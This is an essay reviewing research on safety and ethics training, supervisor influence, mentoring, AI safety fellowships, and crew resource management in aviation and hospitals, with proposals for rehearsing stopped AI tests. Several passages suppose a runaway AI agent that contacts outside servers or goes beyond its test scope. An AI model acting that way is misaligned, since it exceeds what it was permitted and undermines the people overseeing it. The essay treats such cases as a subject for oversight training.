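d = (trained group's mean − untrained group's mean) / standard deviation

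If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained worker scores higher than about 84% of untrained workers when d is 1, and higher than about 58% when d is 0.2.

*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) is the newest meta-analysis. It covers 157 studies and reports its results on a similar scale. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 studies of all kinds of accident prevention, from posters to legislation, found in searches that ended in July 2015. It reports injury results mostly as odds ratios, which divide the odds of injury among trained workers by the odds among untrained workers. A ratio below 1 means trained workers had lower odds of injury.

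| Review | Evidence on training | Knowledge | Behaviour at work | Injuries and health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | 95 quasi-experimental studies | Rose more with engaging methods | Improved with every method | Fell as methods became more engaging |
| Robson and colleagues | 8 randomised trials | d = 2.52 | d = 1.09 | d = −0.04 |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 3 controlled studies of teaching | Not pooled | Not pooled | Odds ratio 0.90 |
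| Bisbey and colleagues | 157 studies of several designs | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.26 for all safety indicators, 0.15 for health and well-being |

The knowledge figure from Robson and colleagues comes from only two trials, which they judged insufficient to support a conclusion. They called the evidence on behaviour strong, but six of the 13 values behind the median of 1.09 come from a single Swedish study of office workers. Using one value per trial gives about the same median, but from only five trials. Most of the courses were short. Of the 34 for which the reviewers could establish the number of sessions, 23 had only one.

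In that Swedish study, researchers gave work groups feedback on how they sat and worked at their computers. When the feedback went to supervisors, the employees' habits improved by well over one standard deviation compared with the untrained groups, yet six months later they scored worse on health. Perhaps people who had just heard about strain noticed more of it. Whether the course looks harmful or very successful therefore depends on which outcome is used to judge it.

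Dyreborg and colleagues found little sign that teaching alone prevents injuries. They combined three controlled studies of lectures and similar lessons for student nurses in China, health workers in Iran and commercial motorcyclists in Nigeria. The combined odds ratio was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.46, so the lessons might have cut the odds of injury by nearly half or raised them by nearly half. In a trial with about 4,000 American postal workers, classes on back injuries combined with practical training and individual coaching showed no benefit either, with an odds ratio of 1.11.

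Injuries are also hard to reduce, and a reduction is even harder to measure. If a company of 100 people has two injuries a year, a course that halves the rate will prevent one a year, which nobody could distinguish from luck. Serious accidents in AI testing are probably rare within any one team, so a company that judged its course by them would face the same problem.

Observational studies tend to be more encouraging. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* describes a French study that followed 755 young workers. Those who had learned about workplace safety at school had about half the injury rate of those who hadn't. This may be because people remember lessons better when they learn them before forming bad habits, but schools that teach safety may also send their pupils to safer firms.

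The reviews overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a trial that taught supermarket workers to use box cutters appears in both Robson's and Dyreborg's. But the 2025 analysis, which draws on many more studies, also shows the overall pattern of large effects on learning, smaller effects on conduct and very small effects on harm.

Bisbey and colleagues report that training generally had weaker effects when it was meant to protect people outside the organisation than when it was meant to protect the trainees themselves, as when a worker learns to handle a box cutter without cutting her fingers. This finding bears directly on AI because an evaluator who halts a runaway agent mostly protects strangers, and delays her own project by doing so.

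According to Dyreborg and colleagues, the most effective measures removed a hazard at its source, without anyone having to decide to use them. The equivalent in an AI test is an automatic block on outside network traffic, which works whether or not the evaluator remembers her course. They caution that training is still essential, but not as the only measure. Someone has to notice when the block has failed, and to resist colleagues who want it switched off temporarily.

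### What supervisors reward

After a course, trainees return to managers who praise some things and complain about others. *Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident* (Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues, 2020) describes how people learn from these reactions what the organisation really wants. If productivity comes first, employees will put safety second, whatever the course taught. An evaluator who halts a run and then has to explain the missed deadline to an annoyed manager learns that deadlines come first, as does everyone who overhears.

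Courses are more likely to prevent some failures than others. *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies* (Ricci, Panari and Pelosi, 2022) draws on the psychologist James Reason's distinction between mistakes and violations. A mistake comes from a lapse of attention or understanding, which a course might correct. In a violation, someone knows the rule and breaks it. Reason linked violations much more closely than mistakes to how committed the company seemed to be to safety. An evaluator who lets a doubtful test run because she didn't recognise the danger needs teaching, but another course is unlikely to help if she recognised it and expected to get into trouble for stopping the test.

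The best evidence that supervisors can change conduct comes from a trial by the safety climate researcher Zohar, described in a review by Dyreborg and colleagues. Zohar assigned groups in an industrial plant to two arms, each with about 190 workers and 18 supervisors, and changed how supervisors in one arm dealt with safety. The odds of minor injury in that arm fell to about a quarter of those in the comparison groups (odds ratio 0.25, interval 0.11 to 0.58), and safe behaviour and climate scores improved. The assignment was only roughly random, but few purely educational programmes in the review came close to this result.

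Attempts elsewhere have been less successful. Researchers gave Danish construction foremen feedback every two weeks on how often they talked to workers about safety, and after 26 weeks one aspect of the safety climate had improved in one of the two groups. In a trial at small metalworking firms, six of eight survey factors rose where managers had received coaching, but seven rose at the comparison firms, where managers had not. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence for little to moderate effects from working through leaders.

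The two Italian studies show how difficult it is to separate the effect of a course from the effect of management. Ricci and colleagues followed 109 workers at two companies through six hours of training over about three months, and trained observers rated their posture, lifting, pace and use of protective equipment. Safety knowledge and the workers' view of management's commitment best predicted safe conduct. But both companies had volunteered, and there was no untrained group. Mazzetti and colleagues surveyed 278 construction workers before and after a 16-hour course. Those who saw a better safety climate at the start reported safer behaviour at the end, and their awareness of risk and their knowledge partly explained the link. But the workers described their own behaviour just as the course finished, so their answers are weak evidence of transfer over time.

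A Swedish telephone company tried several ways of reducing accidents among its drivers and compared the results with a control group over about two years. Drivers who attended an information campaign had somewhat more accidents than the control group (odds ratio 1.39, though this could be chance). Nearly eight hours of practical driver training reduced accidents (odds ratio 0.60), as did three one-hour group discussions (odds ratio 0.53). Colleagues from the drivers' own units led the discussions, and the company had promised to follow up on the drivers' suggestions.

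The discussions may have worked because drivers heard their colleagues say how they intended to drive, which changes what people expect of one another, or because management was visibly paying attention. Dyreborg and colleagues also worry that the discussions could have changed how readily drivers reported accidents. An AI company could easily copy the format by having evaluators meet in small groups to discuss when they would stop a test, with a manager committed beforehand to acting on their requests.

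### Teaching ethics and caution

Handling a tool safely is a narrower skill than behaving honestly when doing so is against one's interests. The closest evidence on that kind of honesty comes from research ethics, banking and computer security.

*Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts et al., 2017) combined studies of ethics courses for scientists. The courses had a moderate positive effect overall, and newer ones did better than those from before 2000. The outcomes were mostly ones a teacher can measure in or near a classroom, such as knowledge, moral reasoning and decisions about written cases. A scientist who reasons well about a case of selective reporting can still leave an awkward result out of their own work later.

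Studies of changes in research conduct report less favourable results. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found that an intervention based on social science findings did not deter these practices as hoped and, if anything, seemed to encourage participants to rationalise them. It also cites evidence that training in research conduct can leave people overconfident about handling ethical problems. An evaluator with a certificate in responsible testing might likewise feel less need to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

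But teaching can change conduct. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomised trials by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which classes on the ethics of eating animals reduced students' meat-eating at a local restaurant. The second trial replicated the result of the first. However, the students were free to choose their own lunch, with no manager pressing them to eat meat.

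A bank is closer to an AI company in this respect. In *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014) surveyed employees of an American bank before and after it introduced ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour, expressed stronger intentions to behave ethically, and thought better of how the bank handled ethics. They also gave more importance to the bank's official values at first, but this effect had faded by the second year, so it probably doesn't explain the lasting improvement in conduct. Employees may have learned from the session what the bank and their colleagues would now expect, and this may have mattered even to those whose own values hadn't changed.

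Employees' reports of what they have seen reflect norms more closely than exam scores do, but these reports depend on perception. After training, staff may notice fewer violations because there are fewer, or because colleagues have become better at hiding them. A comparison within one bank also can't separate the effect of the course from that of a new manager, a change in the law or a scandal at a competitor.

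Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, used a more objective measure. Over several months, they sent employees of a large Californian hospital system simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Employees who clicked were randomly assigned to see either an error page or one of several kinds of lesson. Those who received lessons were only slightly less likely to fall for later emails. There was also no detectable difference between employees who had just taken the annual security course and those who had taken it longer ago, as there should have been if the course had worked and then worn off.

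Most of the hospital employees spent very little time on the lesson page. Those who completed an interactive lesson did better later, but they had chosen to complete it, and people careful enough to finish a lesson may also be careful with email.

The studies measured different things at different times, so their results can't simply be counted for or against training. The science courses were mostly tested soon after they ended, on participants who knew they were being tested. The bank's employees described their office. The hospital's employees didn't know when they would be tested, and the test came during other work. The same course could do well on the first kind of measure and badly on the last.

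The teaching also differed. A lesson that pops up after a mistake should help because the feedback is immediate, but employees saw it as an interruption to close rather than a chance to practise. Anyone who ignored the email got no lesson. The students in the animal ethics classes, by contrast, had time to think and argue. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* adds that researchers often use the same name for different kinds of ethics training and leave out details of their methods, so it is hard to tell which part of a course made it work. For AI safety staff, the hospital's testing method is a useful precedent for the hidden test cases that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

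### Mentoring

A mentor can teach a trainee for months or years, and the trainee sees how the mentor behaves under pressure as well as hearing what the mentor recommends. Mentoring is therefore a plausible way to pass on both good and bad norms.

For *What Do Mentoring and Training in the Responsible Conduct of Research Have to Do with Scientists' Misbehavior?* (2007), Anderson and colleagues surveyed American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health about their ethics training, their mentoring and several kinds of problematic behaviour, including careless handling of data and cutting corners. Among early-career scientists, mentoring about ethics, research or personal matters was associated with lower odds of some kinds of misbehaviour, while mentoring about money or professional survival was associated with higher odds. Formal ethics training was not consistently associated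 with better behaviour. Early-career scientists who had received it were more likely to report problems with data, while mid-career scientists who had received it in more than one form were less likely to report some other problems.

The content of the mentoring therefore seemed to matter, and a mentor who mainly explains how to win grants may also convey that winning them excuses a good deal of bad behaviour. But a survey of this kind can't establish that mentoring caused the difference, because careful scientists may be more likely to seek out ethical mentors. Suppose that 100 careful and 100 careless scientists enter a field, and that 10% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones will misbehave whether or not they are mentored. If 80 of the careful scientists but only 40 of the careless ones find an ethical mentor, then 20 of the 120 mentored scientists (17%) will misbehave, compared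 with 20 of the 80 others (25%), even though mentoring changed nobody's behaviour.

Scientists who are already struggling have more reason both to ask for survival advice and to cut corners, which could also explain the link between the two. The puzzling result for data handling may reflect the fact that people who have studied the rules are better at recognising that they broke one, and may be more willing to admit it. Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by following scientists from before they met their mentors, or by assigning mentors at random.

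Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed a randomised study of tractor safety that comes close to the second design. The study assigned families of 10- to 19-year-olds to three groups, in which the young people received individual feedback from their fathers, from project staff or from nobody. Unsafe behaviour fell by 0.60 standard deviations with feedback from fathers and 0.41 with feedback from staff, but only the result for fathers was statistically significant. The two estimates are too uncertain to show that fathers taught better. The data came from a questionnaire, so some participants may simply have learned the right answers. Still, the trial suggests that feedback from someone who works alongside the learner can help, and a father on a farm is also the supervisor whose approval counts.

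### How people enter AI safety work

Many people come into the field through short courses and fellowships, often after studying or working in something else. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs online courses in which participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. The courses are meant for a fairly wide audience, including people still deciding whether to change career. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is more technical. Its participants spend several weeks in London doing programming exercises on how language models work internally and how to train and evaluate them, and finish with a project of their own.

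MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, resembles an apprenticeship. Applicants compete to work with particular mentors, who are researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Mentors often set their own selection tests. Successful applicants spend a few months on a research project under their mentor. Other fellowships, including one at Anthropic, also pair newcomers with experienced researchers.

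These programmes have several features that helped elsewhere. ARENA participants practise as well as listen, BlueDot groups discuss the material, and MATS fellows get frequent feedback from someone whose opinion affects their career. But a few months is a short time to form a habit, and a fellow may later join an employer with quite different habits.

The programmes mainly publish where participants found work, what research they produced and how useful they thought the programme was. These outcomes don't show whether graduates report failed tests or stop tests that have gone beyond their scope, and all the studies of conduct described above come from other occupations. Even the career figures are hard to interpret because of selection. A fellowship that accepts only the strongest applicants would have an impressive placement record even if it taught them nothing, since many of them would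 have found good jobs anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

A programme's choice of fellows could still affect norms. If mentors prefer applicants who publish fast over those who check results carefully, the fellows will notice. Mentors both teach and supervise fellows, and what they reward determines which lessons fellows apply in their work. Anderson's results suggest that what mentors discuss with them also deserves attention.

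### Which norms a programme could teach

A fellow in AI safety produces evidence that other people may rely on when they decide whether to release a model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research needs stricter epistemic norms than most AI research, meaning stricter standards for when researchers should accept, share or challenge a claim. A capability researcher has to show that a system can do something, while a safety researcher often has to show that it won't, even when someone is trying to make it. If a system behaves safely in 99.9% of tests, the failures in the other 0.1% are more informative than the success rate.

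Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and share their code and data. They would report failures and conflicts of interest, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. The remaining principles cover making sure others can use datasets and models, making hostile review routine, keeping a list of what is still uncertain, and separating conjecture from fact. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details if they said what they had withheld, why, and how someone might get access.

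In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, one met his standard for transparency, and none cited independent verification of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such verification could be as high as 28%, and nobody else checked his coding. The four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial tests, which are the subject of that research. None of the six papers on training models from human feedback or interpreting their inner workings reported such tests.

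That split matters for anyone who runs a fellowship. A fellow whose mentor works on red-teaming will see people attack results every week, while another fellow may never see this during the programme. Even if both attend the same lecture on adversarial testing, only the first has good reason to expect colleagues to attack results, under the definition of a norm used for organisations.

A programme could give all its fellows that experience by having them swap projects halfway through, try to break each other's main result, and publish the critique with the paper. They would be practising with feedback, in front of colleagues, on work that matters to them. Mentors could also use Navaie's scoring guide to rate each principle as absent, partly met or met. In a separate audit of eight papers, raters agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the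 guide covers only what a paper documents, so a fellow could score well and still ignore a warning during a live test.

Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem, because researchers who follow the code when others don't put themselves at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is acute for a fellow who has three months to produce a paper and impress an employer. Arranging a hostile replication may take a month, and it may overturn the result. The rest of the cohort will hear if the mentor writes a strong reference for a fellow whose result failed the test, and they will also hear if the job goes to someone who skipped it.

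## Team training in aviation and hospitals

Airlines train crews together in crew resource management (CRM), whereas most safety courses teach people individually and leave them to take the lesson back to their colleagues. When a first officer practises questioning a captain in a simulator and the captain accepts it, each learns what to expect from the other on a real flight. CRM began around 1980 and tried to change how people in a cockpit treated one another. Hospitals later copied it, and their studies include stronger comparisons than were possible in aviation.

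### The accidents behind the training

In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes how the KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. When his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, the captain replied emphatically that it had and continued the take-off.

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to what his crew told him about it. It also concluded that the other two crew members either hadn't grasped how serious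 the shortage was or hadn't got their concern across. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-79-47* lists five other accidents since 1972 in which the whole crew became preoccupied with one problem, or a junior member's information didn't reach the captain.

In many cockpits, it was normal for copilots to keep quiet. Young quotes the pilot and author Ernest Gann, who recalled that as a copilot he was expected to "keep the log, the flight plan, and my mouth shut." This is a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, and copilots who saw other copilots keep quiet would also have formed the matching empirical expectation.

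The NTSB wanted airlines to teach captains to involve their crews and the rest of the crew to be assertive. Each skill depends on the other, because a first officer who expects a snub has good reason to say nothing, and a captain whose crew never speaks gets no practice in listening. If an airline trained only its junior pilots, they would be challenging captains who hadn't learned to accept it.

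At first the FAA relied on persuasion. It promised to have inspectors urge airlines to add the training, according to correspondence in its *Accident Board Recommendations*. The agency also issued a bulletin on the subject in November 1979. Federal rules now require every major US airline to run an approved programme with initial and recurrent training, according to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training.

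### What crews practise

The FAA's guidance on crew resource management (CRM), *AC 120-51E* (2004), divides the training into initial awareness, recurrent practice with feedback, and continual reinforcement. New pilots start in a classroom, but most of the training that could change norms happens later, in front of other pilots.

Before a take-off or landing, the captain and first officer brief each other on what could go wrong. In poor visibility, for example, the captain might ask the first officer to call out "center line" if the aircraft drifts. A first officer who then speaks up is doing what the captain asked, whereas the same words could sound like criticism without the briefing.

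Scripted challenges make it easier to speak up when nobody has asked. Many airlines teach first officers to state a concern, then propose an action, then take control if the captain doesn't respond to repeated challenges. Because the wording is fixed, a nervous first officer doesn't have to think of a polite way to contradict someone senior, and the captain can tell that the matter is serious.

Crews practise teamwork in a simulator on what looks like an ordinary flight, with problems that range from a change of runway to an engine fire. Most of these problems have more than one safe solution, so the crew has to talk them through. The FAA recommends using complete crews of working pilots, each in their usual position, so that they rehearse with the kind of colleague they will fly with.

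In the debriefing that follows, the pilots identify the threats they faced, how they handled them and what happened. Feedback tends to be most effective when it comes from the pilots themselves and their peers, with a trained facilitator guiding the discussion. Unlike in a lecture, a first officer may hear a captain admit to missing something.

Airlines took years to develop this format. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces CRM in the United States to a 1979 NASA-sponsored workshop, where researchers attributed the human errors in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. United Airlines started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, modelled it on seminars for corporate managers, and had pilots diagnose their own management styles. Many courses of the period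 also used games unrelated to flying, such as deciding which supplies to keep after being lost on the moon. Some pilots dismissed the training as "charm school". Later courses dealt with specific cockpit tasks and met less resistance, though pilots still complained of psychological jargon.

Helmreich and his co-authors wanted airlines to present CRM as a way of managing the errors that every pilot sometimes makes. If a pilot is about to enter the wrong position into the flight computer, a careful briefing may prevent the error. If it doesn't, a colleague who cross-checks the entry can catch it. If the error still gets through, a crew that keeps monitoring its position can correct the course before the aircraft hits a mountain. Pilots who resent advice about their personalities should find it harder to object to CRM presented this way.

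Even a well-designed procedure can become a formality. In August 2013 a cargo aircraft crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB found that the pilots hadn't briefed again when their planned approach changed, so they had different expectations of how they would fly it. A trade magazine later used the crash as an example of how briefings had become one-sided box-ticking. Some airlines now give crews cards with prompts such as "Did I miss anything?", which should help if the captain waits for an answer.

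### How airlines rate teamwork

Instructors need a common way to describe good and bad teamwork if they are going to judge pilots on it. Researchers developed one for European airlines in the late 1990s called NOTECHS, short for non-technical skills, which has four categories divided into 15 elements.

| Category | What the instructor rates |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | Building the team, considering others, supporting them, resolving conflicts |
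| Leadership and management | Using authority and assertiveness, maintaining standards, planning, managing workload |
| Situation awareness | Keeping track of the aircraft's systems, the surroundings and time |
| Decision-making | Diagnosing problems, generating options, assessing risks, reviewing the outcome |

Each element comes with examples of good and bad conduct. Under "considering others", the good example is helping a colleague in a demanding situation and the bad one is hesitating to offer help. Instructors rate conduct on a five-point scale from very poor to very good, and also decide whether it was acceptable. They may judge only observable conduct, not personality. To rate a skill as unacceptable, they must see the problem more than once and explain how it compromised safety.

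These rules protect pilots from an examiner who merely dislikes their manner, but they may miss some of the conduct that sustains a bad norm. A captain who dismisses a mistaken warning might endanger nobody and so avoid an unacceptable rating, yet the first officer will be slower to speak up next time.

European regulators offer NOTECHS as a model that airlines can adapt, but don't require it. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues report in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (2012) that the system has shown good reliability and validity, and that users accept it. They recommended that the US Navy adopt a similar system, because the navy had little idea whether its aviators were using their training in the air.

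The American Advanced Qualification Program connects this kind of assessment to a pilot's qualification. Since 1990 the FAA has let participating airlines design their own training, provided they give every crew CRM training and realistic simulator practice and build CRM into technical instruction. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006), pilots must show proficiency in assessments instead of completing a set number of training hours. The airline first analyses the job task by task, including the teamwork each task needs, and bases the training and assessments on that analysis.

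Assessment includes a full simulated flight. Young, a retired airline captain, says examiners grade how pilots communicate and consider options as well as how they fly. A pilot who flies well but ignores the first officer can therefore do badly. Most of the AI safety credentials described so far lack this kind of assessment.

But a pilot who performs well before an examiner may not behave the same way on a routine flight. Helmreich and colleagues preferred line audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and the pilots' jobs aren't at stake. In some audits, observers found that a significant share of pilots ignored practices they had learned for cockpit automation, such as having a colleague verify changes to the flight computer. An exam could have missed this, because the pilots may have known the procedure.

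### Reactions, attitudes and behaviour

Researchers usually sort the evidence on crew resource management (CRM) training by Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees liked the course, what they learned (including any change in attitudes), whether they behaved differently at work, and whether the organisation became safer. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) applied this scheme to published accounts of training in aviation. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, 2006) updated that review and added medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) statistically combined the results of 16 studies.

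| Review | Evidence | Reactions | Attitudes and knowledge | Behaviour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues | 58 accounts | Positive | Improved | Improved | Unknown |
| *Does crew resource management training work?* | 28 accounts | Positive | Mixed | Mixed | Unknown |
| O'Connor and colleagues | 16 studies | Positive | Improved | Improved | Too little evidence |

Positive reactions are the weakest evidence here. The navy evaluation drew on 51,570 survey responses from aviators between 2000 and 2008, and about 83% agreed that their unit's CRM programme was improving performance and safety. But about 85% of answers across the whole survey were favourable, so CRM was rated no better than average.

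Attitudes are more informative, though they can also differ from behaviour. In a separate questionnaire, more than 500 naval aviators strongly supported open communication and speaking up to senior officers. They were less realistic about themselves, tending to believe that they performed as well in an emergency as in normal operations while recognising that others did not. Aviators who think this way may agree that crew members should challenge one another but see little need for anyone to challenge them.

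When Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course, acceptance of basic CRM ideas had also declined, even among pilots who had received recurrent training. The researchers suggested that managers and examiners might not have reinforced the ideas, or that airlines had stretched the course to cover so many kinds of staff that it lost its purpose. When asked what CRM was, crews typically said that it helped them work together better, but they no longer mentioned reducing errors.

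A small group of pilots at every airline rejected CRM from the beginning, and remedial training had little effect on them. Their colleagues knew who they were. A first officer forms expectations about individual captains as well as about captains in general, so she may speak freely with one captain but keep quiet with another who is known to resent it. An airline could therefore have a high average score for attitudes and still have some cockpits where first officers rarely speak up.

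Courses that airlines bought from one another worked less well than courses designed around an airline's own operations. American courses did even worse abroad, especially where people regard questioning a superior as disrespectful. The reviews pool programmes that differed in these ways, which may explain some of their mixed results. The evidence on behaviour is most encouraging for programmes that combine simulator practice with recurrent training. Line audits showed that these programmes changed what crews did on ordinary flights.

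### What accident rates can't show

In 1959 American airlines had 40 fatal accidents for every million departures, according to Young. The rate is now close to zero. A large part of the fall came before United's first CRM course in 1981, so CRM can't explain that part. Jet engines, better navigation, systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and lessons from earlier crashes all helped, and many of these improvements continued as CRM spread.

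Accidents are also too rare for an airline to use them to judge its own course. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per five million flights, or one a decade on average. A course that halved the risk would reduce this to one every twenty years. If accidents occur at random, the chance of an accident-free decade is about 37% (e⁻¹) without the course and about 61% (e⁻⁰·⁵) with it. An airline that trained everyone and then had no accidents for ten years would have learned little about the course, because more than a third of similar airlines would have the same record without training. Pooling many airlines would provide more accidents to study, but Helmreich and colleagues point out that airlines' programmes vary too much to count as one treatment.

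Military flying is more dangerous, so the navy had more accidents to study. O'Connor and colleagues examined 238 serious mishaps involving fighters, other tactical aircraft and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. They calculated how many mishaps to expect each year if the underlying rate never changed, ran 10,000 simulations on that assumption, and compared the results with the actual yearly totals. The totals varied no more than would be expected by chance, so they found no evidence that the rate had changed.

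This is weak evidence against the training. The navy had introduced CRM in the late 1980s and changed the basic course little during the period studied. If CRM had prevented the same share of mishaps every year, the rate would still have stayed flat. There was also no untrained group to compare with, since every naval aviator has to take the course.

A failure of teamwork contributed to 69% of these mishaps, compared with 56% in an earlier study covering 1990 to 1996. The share could have risen without teamwork getting worse, because it also rises when other mishaps become rarer. For example, if 56 of 100 mishaps involve a teamwork failure and better engineering cuts the other 44 to 25, the share rises to 56 out of 81, or 69%, even though crews work together exactly as they did before.

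### Operating theatres

Surgical patients die or suffer complications far more often than airliners crash, so hospitals can measure results that airlines can't. Hospital courses are similar to those in aviation. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* describes a lecture or discussion about good teamwork, a realistic simulated case, and a debriefing with a skilled facilitator, who often uses video of the team. Staff practise habits such as repeating an instruction back to the person who gave it.

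The best-known favourable result comes from hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Staff learned to challenge one another over risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Coaches followed up in later months. The administration introduced the programme in stages, so Neily and colleagues (2010) could compare trained hospitals with those still waiting for training. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, they reported that deaths fell further at the trained hospitals and that the improvement grew with time in the programme.

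The hospitals were not assigned to training at random, however, and the trained ones started with somewhat higher death rates. Hospitals with unusually high death rates tend to improve even without training, because some of the excess was bad luck. The link with time in the programme makes luck a less convincing explanation, but hospitals that joined early may have had keener managers.

In *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training on surgical outcomes*, Duclos and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned French hospitals to add training based on CRM or carry on as before. All the hospitals already used a surgical checklist. Major complications became much less common in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference between them.

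The trial shows how misleading a study without a comparison group can be. Suppose complications fall by a third both at hospitals that train their teams (from 9% of patients to 6%) and at hospitals that don't (from 8.4% to 5.6%). The training can't be credited with the improvement, but a study of only the trained hospitals would make it look as if training had prevented a third of complications.

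The programme in the veterans' hospitals introduced briefings and checklists along with the training, while the French trial tested what training added to a checklist already in use. Staff in the French comparison hospitals also knew that researchers were counting complications, which may have made them more careful. Even so, the randomised result is a reason to be cautious about promising that team training alone will save lives.

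Hughes and colleagues (2016) were more optimistic. Their meta-analysis, *Saving Lives*, found that team training in health care improved learning, behaviour at work and results for patients. But many of the studies compared the same staff before and after a course, without an untrained group, so a general improvement like the French one could have inflated the apparent benefit. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) had already judged the hospital evidence on behaviour and outcomes inconclusive, because study designs were weak and researchers rarely watched staff at work. They planned a trial in intensive care that would compare trained units with matched untrained ones after a year.

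Many smaller studies rely on self-reports from staff. The systematic review *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* includes studies of CRM courses after which participants felt more able to lead a team, or nurses and doctors thought better of the teamwork around them. The review grades the evidence from several of these studies as low quality. Staff who think better of their colleagues' teamwork may have changed their expectations, which are part of a norm, but researchers would still have to check whether those staff challenge a surgeon who is about to make a mistake.

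### Michigan and England

A programme in more than 100 Michigan intensive care units aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that hospitals place in large veins to deliver drugs. Doctors had to follow a short list of precautions, such as washing their hands and covering the patient with sterile drapes. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues were to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported a large and lasting fall in infections.

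*The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* describes the programme as a complex social intervention and rejects as a myth the view, held by many people, that the checklist explained its success. A nurse can use a checklist to see that a doctor has missed a step, but she may still be afraid to say so.

In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Dixon-Woods and colleagues argued that hospitals joined the programme partly because others were joining, and that regular contact between units created a community whose members felt pressure to keep up. Staff could learn that units like theirs had cut infections, which made it harder to treat infections as an unavoidable side effect of intensive care. The programme also regularly sent each unit its own infection rate, so a unit with a poor rate could no longer assume it was doing as well as the others.

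In Bicchieri's terms, staff would have learned from the network both what their peers did and what their peers expected of them. They couldn't have learned this from infection figures alone, because a unit can have a low rate through luck or healthier patients. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed their explanation after the programme had succeeded. Nobody ran a version without the network or without the feedback, so the contribution of each is unknown.

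England tried to repeat Michigan's success in more than 200 intensive care units. Its programme, Matching Michigan, brought in groups of units at different times, so units still waiting to join could serve as a comparison. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections fell substantially, but they were also falling in units that hadn't yet joined, and the programme didn't clearly speed up the decline. Something else was probably responsible for much of the improvement. However, some of the waiting units may have begun preparing early, which would hide part of the programme's effect. The Michigan study had no comparison group, so a similar trend may have contributed to its results.

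In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) examined why the English programme hadn't done better. They interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part. English hospitals had already been through national campaigns against infection, which left less room for improvement. A government agency ran the English programme, while Michigan's had grown out of cooperation between hospitals and clinicians. That difference can lead English staff to see the same checklist as another instruction from above rather than a shared professional standard.

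The feedback was also hard to compare between units. In *What Counts?* (2012), Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that English units collected and reported infection data in different ways, so a unit that looked hard for infections could appear worse than one that didn't. Staff who know this can dismiss an unfavourable comparison, which then puts little pressure on them to change.

### Rehearsing a stopped AI test

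AI evaluation teams could copy much of the cockpit format. Before an overnight run, the lead evaluator would state the permitted scope, say who is watching which monitor, and ask a junior colleague to call "out of scope, stopping" if the agent contacts an outside server. An instructor would then stage a breach in a sealed environment. The lead might pretend that the client needs the results by morning, so that the junior evaluator has to stop the run under pressure from the lead. Afterwards the team would discuss when each of them noticed the problem and why they waited.

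The team could rehearse with the tools it uses every day and use the logs to measure how long it took to respond. An instructor could adapt NOTECHS to rate how the lead reacted, but should drop the requirement that conduct must compromise safety to be rated as bad, because a lead who ridicules a false alarm does damage even though the agent was harmless. A company could also copy the Advanced Qualification Program on a small scale by giving control of high-risk tests only to teams that have passed such an exercise.

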